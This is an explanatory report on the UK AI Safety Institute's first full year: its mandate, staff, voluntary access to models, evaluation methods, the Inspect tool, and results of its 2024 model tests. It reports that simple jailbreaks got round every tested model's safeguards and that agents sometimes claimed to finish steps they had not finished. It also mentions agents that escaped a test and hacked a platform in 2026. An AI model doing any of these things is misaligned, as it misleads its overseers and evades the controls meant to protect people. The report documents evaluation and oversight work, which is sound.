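# The UK AI Safety Institute in 2024

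## What the institute was, who ran it and how it grew

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a research organisation inside the British government that tested the most advanced artificial intelligence models for dangerous capabilities. The government launched it in November 2023, so 2024 was its first full year. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which gave it three tasks: evaluating AI systems, researching AI safety, and sharing what it learned with other governments, companies, academics and the public. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

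Its work involved evaluating frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before the developer releases the model to the public, while the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch.

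### Origin and mandate

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It started work in June, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. Five months later Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) credited the summit with securing nine leading AI companies' agreement to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and with ministers' decision to keep the Taskforce going with a larger mission. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the change as putting the Taskforce on "a permanent footing". The institute took on only the Taskforce's safety work, while Donelan's department kept the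 jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and trying to strengthen the country's AI industry.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that Donelan presented to Parliament, makes the case for a state testing body. Most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also depend on secret knowledge. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a chemical weapon, an evaluator has to know which information is hard to get. The department argued that only governments could run such tests.

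The department named four areas for early evaluations: "dual-use" capabilities that could help criminals or hostile states, such as skill in cyberattacks, biology or chemistry; effects on society, including manipulation and bias; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive human operators or copy itself without help. The remit covered general-purpose systems and narrow systems with high potential for harm.

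According to the founding paper, evaluations might miss the upper limit of a model's abilities, and AISI would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one. Partly for this reason, research was a separate task, with projects to include better evaluation methods and neglected approaches to building safer systems. The third task was information exchange, because companies had no clear channel for telling the government about their models, while competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. The department thought AISI might act as a trusted go-between.

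AISI's emphasis shifted within a year. In 2023 the department wanted it to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. By November 2024 its mission was to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI, according to *Our First Year*, the institute's anniversary review by Ilott and Leung. Information exchange had expanded into a broader attempt to build global standards with other governments and the companies, which included an April 2024 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). AISI had also released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use, and had begun offering grants to outside researchers.

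AISI also provided the secretariat for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of existing research that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to carry out. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part. An interim version came out in May 2024.

### The people in charge

Hogarth stayed on as chair when the Taskforce became AISI, and he was its public voice for the first half of 2024, writing the progress reports and recruiting in person. Oliver Ilott was director. AISI also kept the Taskforce's external advisory board, whose members included Bengio, Anne Keast-Butler, who directs the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. Few research groups have senior intelligence and security officials as advisers, and their presence fits the department's argument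 about secret knowledge.

Hogarth announced two research directors on 5 February 2024. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined to lead the work on societal impacts. Geoffrey Irving had led a team at OpenAI and then one at Google DeepMind working on the safety of very advanced AI. He was best known for "debate", a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess claims too difficult to check alone. Yarin Gal, an associate professor, was already a research director. Jade Leung had arrived from OpenAI in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024.

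The same announcement recorded two departures. David Krueger, an academic who had helped set up the Taskforce, returned to university work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had introduced as a research director the previous October, would not continue in that role. Hogarth wrote that the two sides would find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could focus on other projects.

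Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024, so he was not there for the first quarter of the year. By October he was chief scientist.

That month Irving published *Why I joined AISI*, which gave two reasons for leaving industry. First, he thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Many approaches could work given enough time, but all still needed important conceptual or experimental steps before anybody could rely on them, and researchers had known about many of the open problems for years. Second, he thought most people at the AI companies meant well, but the market pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. He argued that governments could help the companies coordinate on safer choices, but needed to see the risks clearly to do so. He told Time magazine, "in the absence of sufficient progress,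 I need to work on coordination instead."

Irving's second reason was that one more senior researcher would make more difference at AISI. All of AI safety was short of people, he wrote, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He also had a more personal reason, which was that safety work inside a company also speeds up AI progress. He believed this tradeoff was often worth making, but it had made him uneasy.

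The post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and it presents the move in the best light. In it, Irving recalls asking, while he was still deciding whether to join, what he would work on if AISI already had evaluations covered. One of the replies was "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. By October he was spending most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In 2026, as he prepared to leave for family reasons, he wrote that he had been wrong to expect that advising on policy would mean giving up technical safety research. He had believed that such research belonged inside the companies, but he now thought there was far more room for independent work than he had expected.

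### Staff, money and recruitment

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, an adviser to the technology secretary. By 5 February 2024 AISI had 23 technical researchers, and Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. On 20 May he reported that it had over 30, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). These figures leave out policy and operations staff.

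To meet the target, AISI had to hire faster than it had in the spring. It had grown from 23 researchers to just over 30 in three and a half months, or a little more than two a month. From May onwards, it would have needed to add nearly three a month to reach even 50 by the end of December, and about four a month to reach 60.

It is unclear whether the team reached its public target of 60 by December 2024. Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in their November review. The AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff on its website in 2026, so the team passed 60 at some point, but the last firm number for 2024 is from May.

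Hogarth preferred to measure the team by its combined years of experience with frontier AI, which he called its "core KPI", or key performance indicator. He reported that the total had grown from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. Senior hires raise this total more than junior ones, which matches how he recruited. When he and Rajkumar were hiring for the Taskforce in July 2023, one candidate doubted that they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth told the story when Irving signed on. By February 2024, AISI was also working with more than 20 outside organisations, twice as many as at the previous report, and several of them were helping to build its tests.

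AISI's budget for 2024 is hard to determine. The £100 million was the initial investment in the Taskforce, not a yearly allowance for AISI. The department promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024/25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, provided that AISI could show it still needed the money, but the founding paper does not give the amount. In 2026, the AI Security Institute gave its funding as £66 million per financial year, but it was much bigger by then, so the figure is a poor guide to its 2024 budget. AISI also had priority access to the government's research computers, including the Isambard-AI machine at Bristol, which was valuable because its work involved running large models many times.

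Pay is the obvious difficulty for a government department trying to hire from OpenAI and DeepMind. Hogarth gave no salaries in either of his 2024 progress reports. He promoted the jobs by emphasizing the mission and the colleagues, and described AISI as a startup inside the government. Irving included "acceptable food" in his list of its attractions. Companies and charities had also offered to second staff to the institute.

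### The San Francisco office

On 20 May 2024, the day before a second international AI summit opened in Seoul, Donelan announced that AISI would open its first overseas office, in San Francisco, that summer. *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* (Landi, 2024) gave the main purpose as getting closer to the region's large AI companies. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* named Anthropic and OpenAI among them and added the aims of recruiting Bay Area engineers and strengthening the relationship with US AISI. Recruiting may have been the most pressing aim, given the hiring target. People with experience of frontier models were concentrated around San Francisco, and an office there would spare them a move to London.

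The first team would consist of technical staff under a research director, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. The government did not give the number of posts or describe the roles, and Hogarth wrote only that the vacancies would open soon. Two days after the announcement, Sunak called a general election. His party lost it on 4 July, and the ministers who had planned the office left power.

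The San Francisco office was planned for a particular season, but there is no clear evidence that it opened on schedule, and the record gives no opening date. Ilott and Leung's November review covered AISI's international work at some length without mentioning San Francisco, and AISI's 2026 description of itself doesn't mention an office there either. These omissions are weak evidence, since a small office might have gone unmentioned. But the announcement had presented the office as a milestone, and a thriving branch would have been an easy success to report.

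### No power to demand a model

AISI could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. The founding paper states that AISI "is not a regulator", and no law required developers to hand over a model, answer questions about it or wait for results. Companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce earlier in 2023, and the department wrote that it would "seek" the same for AISI.

The Sunak government deliberately held off on regulation. Hogarth explained in May 2024 that it thought early or overly broad regulation could damage innovation, and wanted to build the ability to measure risks first. That order makes sense, since a regulator that cannot test a model has little to base a decision on. A voluntary arrangement also made it easier for companies to cooperate with a new and unproven body.

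The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, argued that the arrangement was already failing. In a post on 17 May 2024, reported by Computer Weekly, it cited a Politico investigation which found that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the agreed early access to their latest models. The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that AISI could not block a release or attach conditions such as further tests, even if it found something alarming. It concluded that a testing regime is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

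Three days later Hogarth reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing, though he did not name any. In November Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced models. Access had improved, or had at least become easier to discuss publicly. The objection about powers still stood, because voluntary cooperation gives a government little leverage in the most important case, when the tests go badly and the company wants to launch anyway.

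The July election brought in a Labour government under Keir Starmer, and by November it had announced plans to put AISI on a statutory footing. An Act of Parliament would then define the body and its duties. Ministers had created AISI without legislation and could change it the same way. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan as a step towards "the power and independence" that AISI needed, and expected it to give developers long-term clarity about how to work with the institute, but they did not specify which powers it should have. A law could secure AISI's existence and its independence from ministers while still allowing companies to refuse it access to their models.

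Two years later, there was still no such law. In September 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The legal changes it described as under consideration centred on a cyber security bill and included ways to report serious AI incidents and better protection for essential services such as hospitals.

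The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, gave the fullest account of the gap. The MPs on the committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but found that it still depended on voluntary cooperation, which guaranteed neither access to new models before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. The ten gaps they listed in the British framework included the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any power to halt a deployment. On 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, about the risks of AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham read aloud from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before and called for "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI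 debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A day later, in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners complained of the government's "continued failure" to regulate. At the start of December 2026 AISI still needed companies' consent to test their models, as it had in November 2023.

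## How the institute tested models, and what it found in spring 2024

AISI needed companies' consent only to test unreleased models. It could query a public model much as any customer could, and its first published results, in May 2024, covered five public models. By November it had evaluated 16 models, according to Ilott and Leung.

AISI did not have enough staff to test every model. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, explains that it chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, using as rough guides the computing power used to train them and how easily people would be able to access them.

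### Four kinds of test

The cheapest method was the automated question set. AISI put hundreds of questions to a model, and a second model marked the answers. Most published tests of this kind used multiple choice, which a computer can mark easily. AISI mostly asked open-ended questions instead, and the answers were typically 100 to 400 words long. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, 2024) gives two reasons for avoiding multiple choice. A model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, and real users don't give a chatbot four options to choose from.

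Each question had to sound as if it came from the kind of person whose misuse worried the evaluators, so a novice's question might contain a common misconception that the model needed to notice. Marking guidance for each question described partly correct answers as well as correct ones, so that evaluators could spot gradual improvement early. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically collected five answers to each question and averaged the marks, since a model answers differently each time. When a new model was much stronger than earlier ones or came from an unfamiliar family, human experts marked about 50 of its answers per question set to check the automated marker. AISI also had people answer the questions for comparison, but when it paid them a bonus for each correct answer, some typed a short wrong answer to anything that looked hard and moved on.

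AISI also used repeated questioning to study effects on society. In one early experiment, it described teenagers to a model and asked for career advice. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

Other tests had the model carry out tasks as an agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can work in steps. The prompts, tools and code around the model are its scaffold. A typical scaffold lets the model write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. To test security skills, AISI relied heavily on Capture the Flag (CTF) challenges, in which the agent has to find a string of text, the "flag", hidden in a computer system. The agent can reach the flag only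 by solving a security problem, and a program can mark the result because each challenge has a fixed flag.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probed what a model could do and whether its safeguards held. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes two versions. Experts either worked through the steps of a particular scenario, such as a specific crime, or gave the model a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and saw how far it got. Red-teaming gave more detail than a question set, but it was expensive. The experts usually tried each scenario only once, so a success would show that a model could help but not how often it would.

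Human uplift studies were the most direct test of whether access to a model makes a person more dangerous, which is the question a government cares about. They resembled randomised controlled trials in medicine. Some participants had access to the model, others had only existing tools such as internet search, and AISI compared how well they did. The participants might be novices or computer science undergraduates. Researchers had to find harmless tasks that still revealed something about the dangerous ones. These studies took too long for AISI to run one on every risk.

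AISI piloted a tiered system. It began with automated tests, which took one to two weeks, including checks and a written report. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of manual work, with some red-teaming. A large jump in ability could justify several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. However, the automated tests might miss a danger, and then nobody would run the more thorough ones. AISI listed this as an open scientific question.

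With any of the four methods, a model may fail a test because it is incapable of the task, or because the testers used the wrong prompt or a poor scaffold. AISI tried to draw out each model's full ability by adjusting prompts, adding tools, training the model further and getting round its safeguards. It did this on one set of tasks and took its measurements on another, to avoid tuning the model to the test. AISI wrote that it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a determined user might.

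### Inspect

AISI wrote its tests in Inspect, a software library that its engineer JJ Allaire created. An Inspect test has three parts, which the documentation illustrates with a small example about false beliefs, based on a psychological test of whether someone understands what other people know.

The dataset is a table with an input and a target in each row. In one row, the input is a story in which Noah leaves the patio and Hannah then moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, followed by the question of where Hannah will look for the sweater. The target is "pantry", because Hannah moved it herself. A model that mixed her up with Noah might answer "bucket".

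The solver is the procedure for running the model. In the simplest case, it sends the question and collects the answer. The example chains three steps, in which the model reasons step by step, gives an answer, and then criticises it. In an agent test, the solver would be the scaffold, with all its tools.

The scorer compares the final answer with the target. Because the model might reply in a full sentence, the example uses a second model to judge whether the answer matches. A simple text comparison is enough for a CTF challenge.

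To run the test, the user types one command with the name of a model. Inspect works through the table, reports a score and saves a log. To run the same test on another company's model, the user changes the name in the command. This helps a body that has to compare models from several companies, because differences in score are then less likely to come from differences in the test.

The government released Inspect, an AI safety testing platform, to the public on 10 May 2024. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), no state-backed body had previously led the development of such a platform and opened it for wider use. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect UK government backed open source AI testing platform* records that AISI chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.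 Deborah Raji, a Mozilla research fellow who works on AI accountability, welcomed the release as a "testament to the power of public investment" in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*.

Inspect was a tool for building tests, and at first users had to supply most of the tests themselves. On 13 November AISI added Inspect Evals, dozens of ready-made evaluations that it had built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. They covered coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, safeguards and general knowledge. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that research groups had been building the same tests separately, so few people checked each other's code. Agent tests, which had been especially slow to set up, now ran with a single command.

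By then more than 50 people had contributed code to Inspect, and its users included other governments and some of the leading AI developers. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains why Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect. Apollo worried about losing control over design decisions, waiting longer for new features and spending weeks moving its old tests across. It switched anyway after a three-month trial, partly because sharing tests with partners who used other software had been difficult, and partly because AISI's team often answered hard questions within hours.

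When AISI published its *Engineering Playbook* in June 2026, Inspect had more than 240 contributors, and its companion collection, *Inspect Evals*, had over 200 evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had built its own testing platform on Inspect and called it "absolutely central" to its work. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection instead of AISI, and its page asks for code only from contributors it has approved in advance.

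### The results of May 2024

AISI ran its first published tests in April 2024 and released the results on 20 May. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (AISI, 2024) describes five language models from "major labs", all already in public use, and calls them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

To test the models' cyber abilities, AISI gave them 83 public capture-the-flag challenges for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students and 10 written by its own experts. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university challenges, they sometimes worked out how a file functioned but made no progress on any other type of problem.

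The private challenges checked for memorisation, since solutions to the public ones might have been in the models' training data. The models did about equally well on both sets, and AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the scores. This is reasonable, but with ten challenges, each is worth ten percentage points, so only a large gap would have been visible. The scoring was also generous, because each model had three attempts at a challenge and needed to succeed only once. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once about 66% of the time.

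The models answered more than 600 private questions written by experts on basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. For comparison, human experts with PhDs or relevant work experience also answered questions. They could search the web and had up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. Purple beat the experts on some advanced biology questions that asked for experimental ideas. Models sometimes used functions that did not exist when answering questions about programming lab robots.

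The reliability of these scores depends partly on the automated marker. AISI checked it with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two markers agree beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of answers on which the markers agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each awards each mark. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa was 0.8 between human experts, but only 0.52 between the automated marker and the humans. If chance alone would produce agreement on 40% of answers, for example, two humans would agree on 88%, and the marker would agree with a human on about 71%.

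That is a sizeable gap, but most of the disagreement was over which answers deserved partial credit. The marker called an answer correct when humans had called it incorrect less than 1% of the time. The headline finding is therefore fairly safe from marking errors, but the finding about Yellow is less so because it concerns incomplete answers, on which the marker was least reliable. AISI kept improving the marker after the exercise. In September, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets, using a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 also means perfect agreement.

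The models were compared with only two experts on each basic biology question and three on each question about chemistry and lab automation. Matching an expert also didn't mean answering most questions correctly. On the question sets in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

AISI acknowledged that its May tests measured knowledge, and it was still running uplift studies to find out whether that knowledge would help anyone build a weapon. Before the Bletchley summit, it had found that models and web search often gave users about the same information. Models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, which a search engine could not, but they were also wrong often enough that they might make a novice perform worse.

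**Agents.** AISI sorted the agent tasks, mostly in software engineering, by how long a human expert would need. Short tasks took under an hour, such as fixing a fault on a Linux computer. Long ones, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, although some attempts reached early milestones. Green completed fewer than 10% of the short tasks.

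The models often failed in mundane ways. On short tasks they made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks they made sensible plans but then failed to test their work properly or correct an early mistake, and they sometimes reported finishing steps that they had not finished. A better scaffold might have prevented some of these failures. On GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, AISI's scaffold scored 25% and the best scored 32%. AISI's scaffold was good, but its results may understate what the models could do with other tools.

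AISI reported safeguard results for four of the five models, leaving out Yellow. When the testers simply asked harmful questions, most models usually refused, though Green complied with up to 28% of one private set of questions. The testers also used basic jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should make it refuse. With these, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

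AISI also checked whether jailbroken models gave accurate answers, since their compliance would matter less if the answers were useless. It asked them harmless questions on similar subjects and found that the jailbreaks did not make the answers much less accurate. This evidence is indirect, since accuracy could differ on the harmful questions themselves. Still, this was probably the most important result of the exercise. Some models had expert-level knowledge of sensitive science, and simple methods could bypass the protections that were supposed to control access to it.

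These scores are now far out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models completed software tasks of an hour or more over 40% of the time and beat the expert baseline in biology by up to 60%. AISI could still jailbreak every system it tested, although one recent system took an expert over seven hours to jailbreak. In spring 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, the second model to do so.

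### What AISI kept back

Readers of the May results could not tell which products they described. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that AISI had released only partial results, and that nobody outside knew whether it had tested the companies' latest versions. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, doubted that the tests had included GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was almost certainly right, for the innocent reason that AISI had tested public models in April and OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until mid-May, but people had to work this out for themselves.

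Because of the secrecy, independent researchers could not repeat the tests or compare the results with the developers' claims. A business choosing between models could not identify and avoid Green, which answered some harmful questions without any jailbreak. Publicity might also have pushed a company to fix its safeguards.

AISI said it kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them. It said it also withheld some results because they contained commercial secrets or information relevant to national security. AISI gave the detailed findings on each model to its developer, which was best placed to fix any problems. It planned to have an external panel review future publications.

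AISI also held to its founding position that it would not certify any model as safe. Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates". AISI could not have known enough to issue any. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and that evaluators could rule out misuse only if they were better than every potential attacker at finding ways to exploit the model.

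These are good reasons to keep the questions secret and to publish nothing that would help someone build a weapon, but much weaker reasons to hide the models' names. Revealing which company made Purple would not have exposed any test questions. Naming a model with weak safeguards might have attracted attackers, but all four models had failed, so an attacker would have learned little from the names. AISI may have wanted to protect its relationships with the companies, whose cooperation it needed to test unreleased models, though it did not give this as a reason.

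AISI's later practice suggests that it could have been more open. It named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 when it reported on them at the end of 2024, and in 2026 it published assessments of several named models' hacking abilities. But such reports were rare for a long time. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, compared with 22 models that AISI had tested without naming them. In December 2025, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

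## Testing unreleased models with the United States

US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. The US government announced it in November 2023, the same month that the UK government launched AISI. AISI had about ten times as much money as US AISI, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), but the largest AI companies were American.

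### The memorandum of April 2024

Donelan and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the two institutes' plans to develop shared methods and infrastructure for evaluations, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, work together on technical research, explore staff exchanges and share information. Two weeks later, Donelan told Parliament in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches.

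All of these were statements of intent, and no company was a party to the memorandum, so it gave neither institute a right to see any company's models. It also limited information sharing to what national laws and existing contracts allowed. A company could presumably stop AISI from sharing its results by including a term against it in their agreement.

The government announced a similar partnership with Canada in May, and by November ten AI safety institutes had formed an international network, according to Ilott and Leung. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies voluntarily committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

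### Getting access before release

The companies first promised access in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street. Sunak announced the next month that they would give "early or priority access" to their models. Officials then had to work out what this meant, and TIME describes the negotiations as strained.

The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. Testers could have used the weights to study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

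AISI would be sending its questions to computers that the companies owned, and some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could train its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to enter classified information. Its testers asked about harmless substitutes instead. Irving's example was a harmless virus, since a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with one can do the same for a dangerous virus.

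By February 2024 the companies were impatient to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). Unnamed sources close to the companies pointed out that the law did not oblige them to change or delay a product because of AISI's findings. Hogarth replied that the companies had agreed to testing before release and that AISI was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said of the companies that if AISI found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching".

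A month later, the Chancellor announced in his Budget that AISI had evaluated frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024) called these the first such evaluations by any government. The announcement suggested broader testing than Hogarth described in his May report for the AI Security Institute, where he referred to only one model tested before deployment and did not name it.

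The model tested before release was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* linked Gemini Ultra to AISI's testing in its summary of the Financial Times report. TIME later confirmed the pre-release test through three people who knew about it, two of whom said that AISI had found no significant new risks.

Even if the three developers had withheld early access, as Politico reported that spring, they had not necessarily broken a promise, because "early or priority access" did not specify which models it covered or how long before release AISI should get them. Independent testers had no better access. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

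Anthropic gave AISI a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model on 20 June 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* records that AISI shared its results with US AISI under the memorandum. US AISI did not yet have its own access agreements. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, according to TIME, and Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that they covered new models before and after release.

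A critic complained in a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that AISI seemed to have received only "maximally shallow access". Safety training can make a model look less capable than it is by causing the model to refuse some questions and hedge its answers to others. Anthropic's own team had used "internal research techniques" to get answers without refusals, but its addendum did not mention giving AISI access to these techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off safety filters. The critic worried that AISI would miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time and better techniques, would eventually find.

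The critic inferred this from what Anthropic left out, but Anthropic may not have described the access in full. AISI could also get round refusals itself, since basic jailbreaks had worked on every model whose safeguards it reported on in May. But the critic was right that the access had limits. Irving told TIME that ruling out dangerous behaviour more confidently would take experiments that, with AISI's current access, "can only be conducted at the labs". He said AISI would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

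### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and published a joint report on 19 November. The memorandum had required only a joint test of a public model. Each institute ran its own tests, which covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards, and the two compared methods and interpretations. UK AISI withheld its biology results, so the published biology findings came only from US AISI.

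For the cyber tests, AISI used 47 Capture the Flag challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that its own staff and outside experts had written. Reviewers rated each one by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" had one to three years of professional experience. The instructions were minimal, typically giving the address where the flag was hidden and asking the model to find it.

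The upgraded model solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges and 36% of the 14 apprentice ones, with ten attempts at each. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 82% and 29%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 52% and 0%. Every model failed three challenges rated at practitioner level or above, which required at least three years' experience.

AISI's testers then took three challenges that the upgraded model had failed and gave it hints or corrected its work to find out how much human help it needed. In one challenge, it found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the hardest, even with hints. In another, the testers gave it the right strategy and some of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. In the third, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Three challenges are a small sample, but they show that the model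 often analysed the problem correctly and then failed at the execution, which the percentages do not show. A novice working with it would probably have got stuck at the same point.

In AISI's tests, the upgraded model scored 66% on software engineering, against 64% for the best of the other models, and 47% on general reasoning, against 35%. TIME reported that the joint tests had found this version of Claude better than any other tested model at software tasks that might speed up AI research. It did have the highest average software score, but its lead in AISI's tests was only two percentage points. US AISI measured a larger gap on its own tests, 57% to 48%, but found that the improvement over the June version was not statistically significant.

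AISI tried public and private jailbreaks and found that the model's safeguards could be "routinely circumvented", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. US AISI used only public jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models, and that companies could also use protections other than built-in safeguards against misuse.

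### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their report on it on 18 December. AISI again withheld its biology results. This time the report had no section on safeguards. The institutes gave no reason, but the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so jailbreaking it would have revealed little about the finished product.

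The test version also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests. In one of AISI's tasks, the model had to answer questions correctly even if the tools it was given were faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of its attempts, while OpenAI's earlier o1-preview had succeeded in 73%. The tool problems probably explain much of the drop, since OpenAI is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at reasoning.

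The main British results from the two reports were:

| AISI's test | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Upgraded Sonnet (December) | o1 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, non-expert level | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 46% | 36% or 46% |
| Software engineering | 66% | 67% | 50% |

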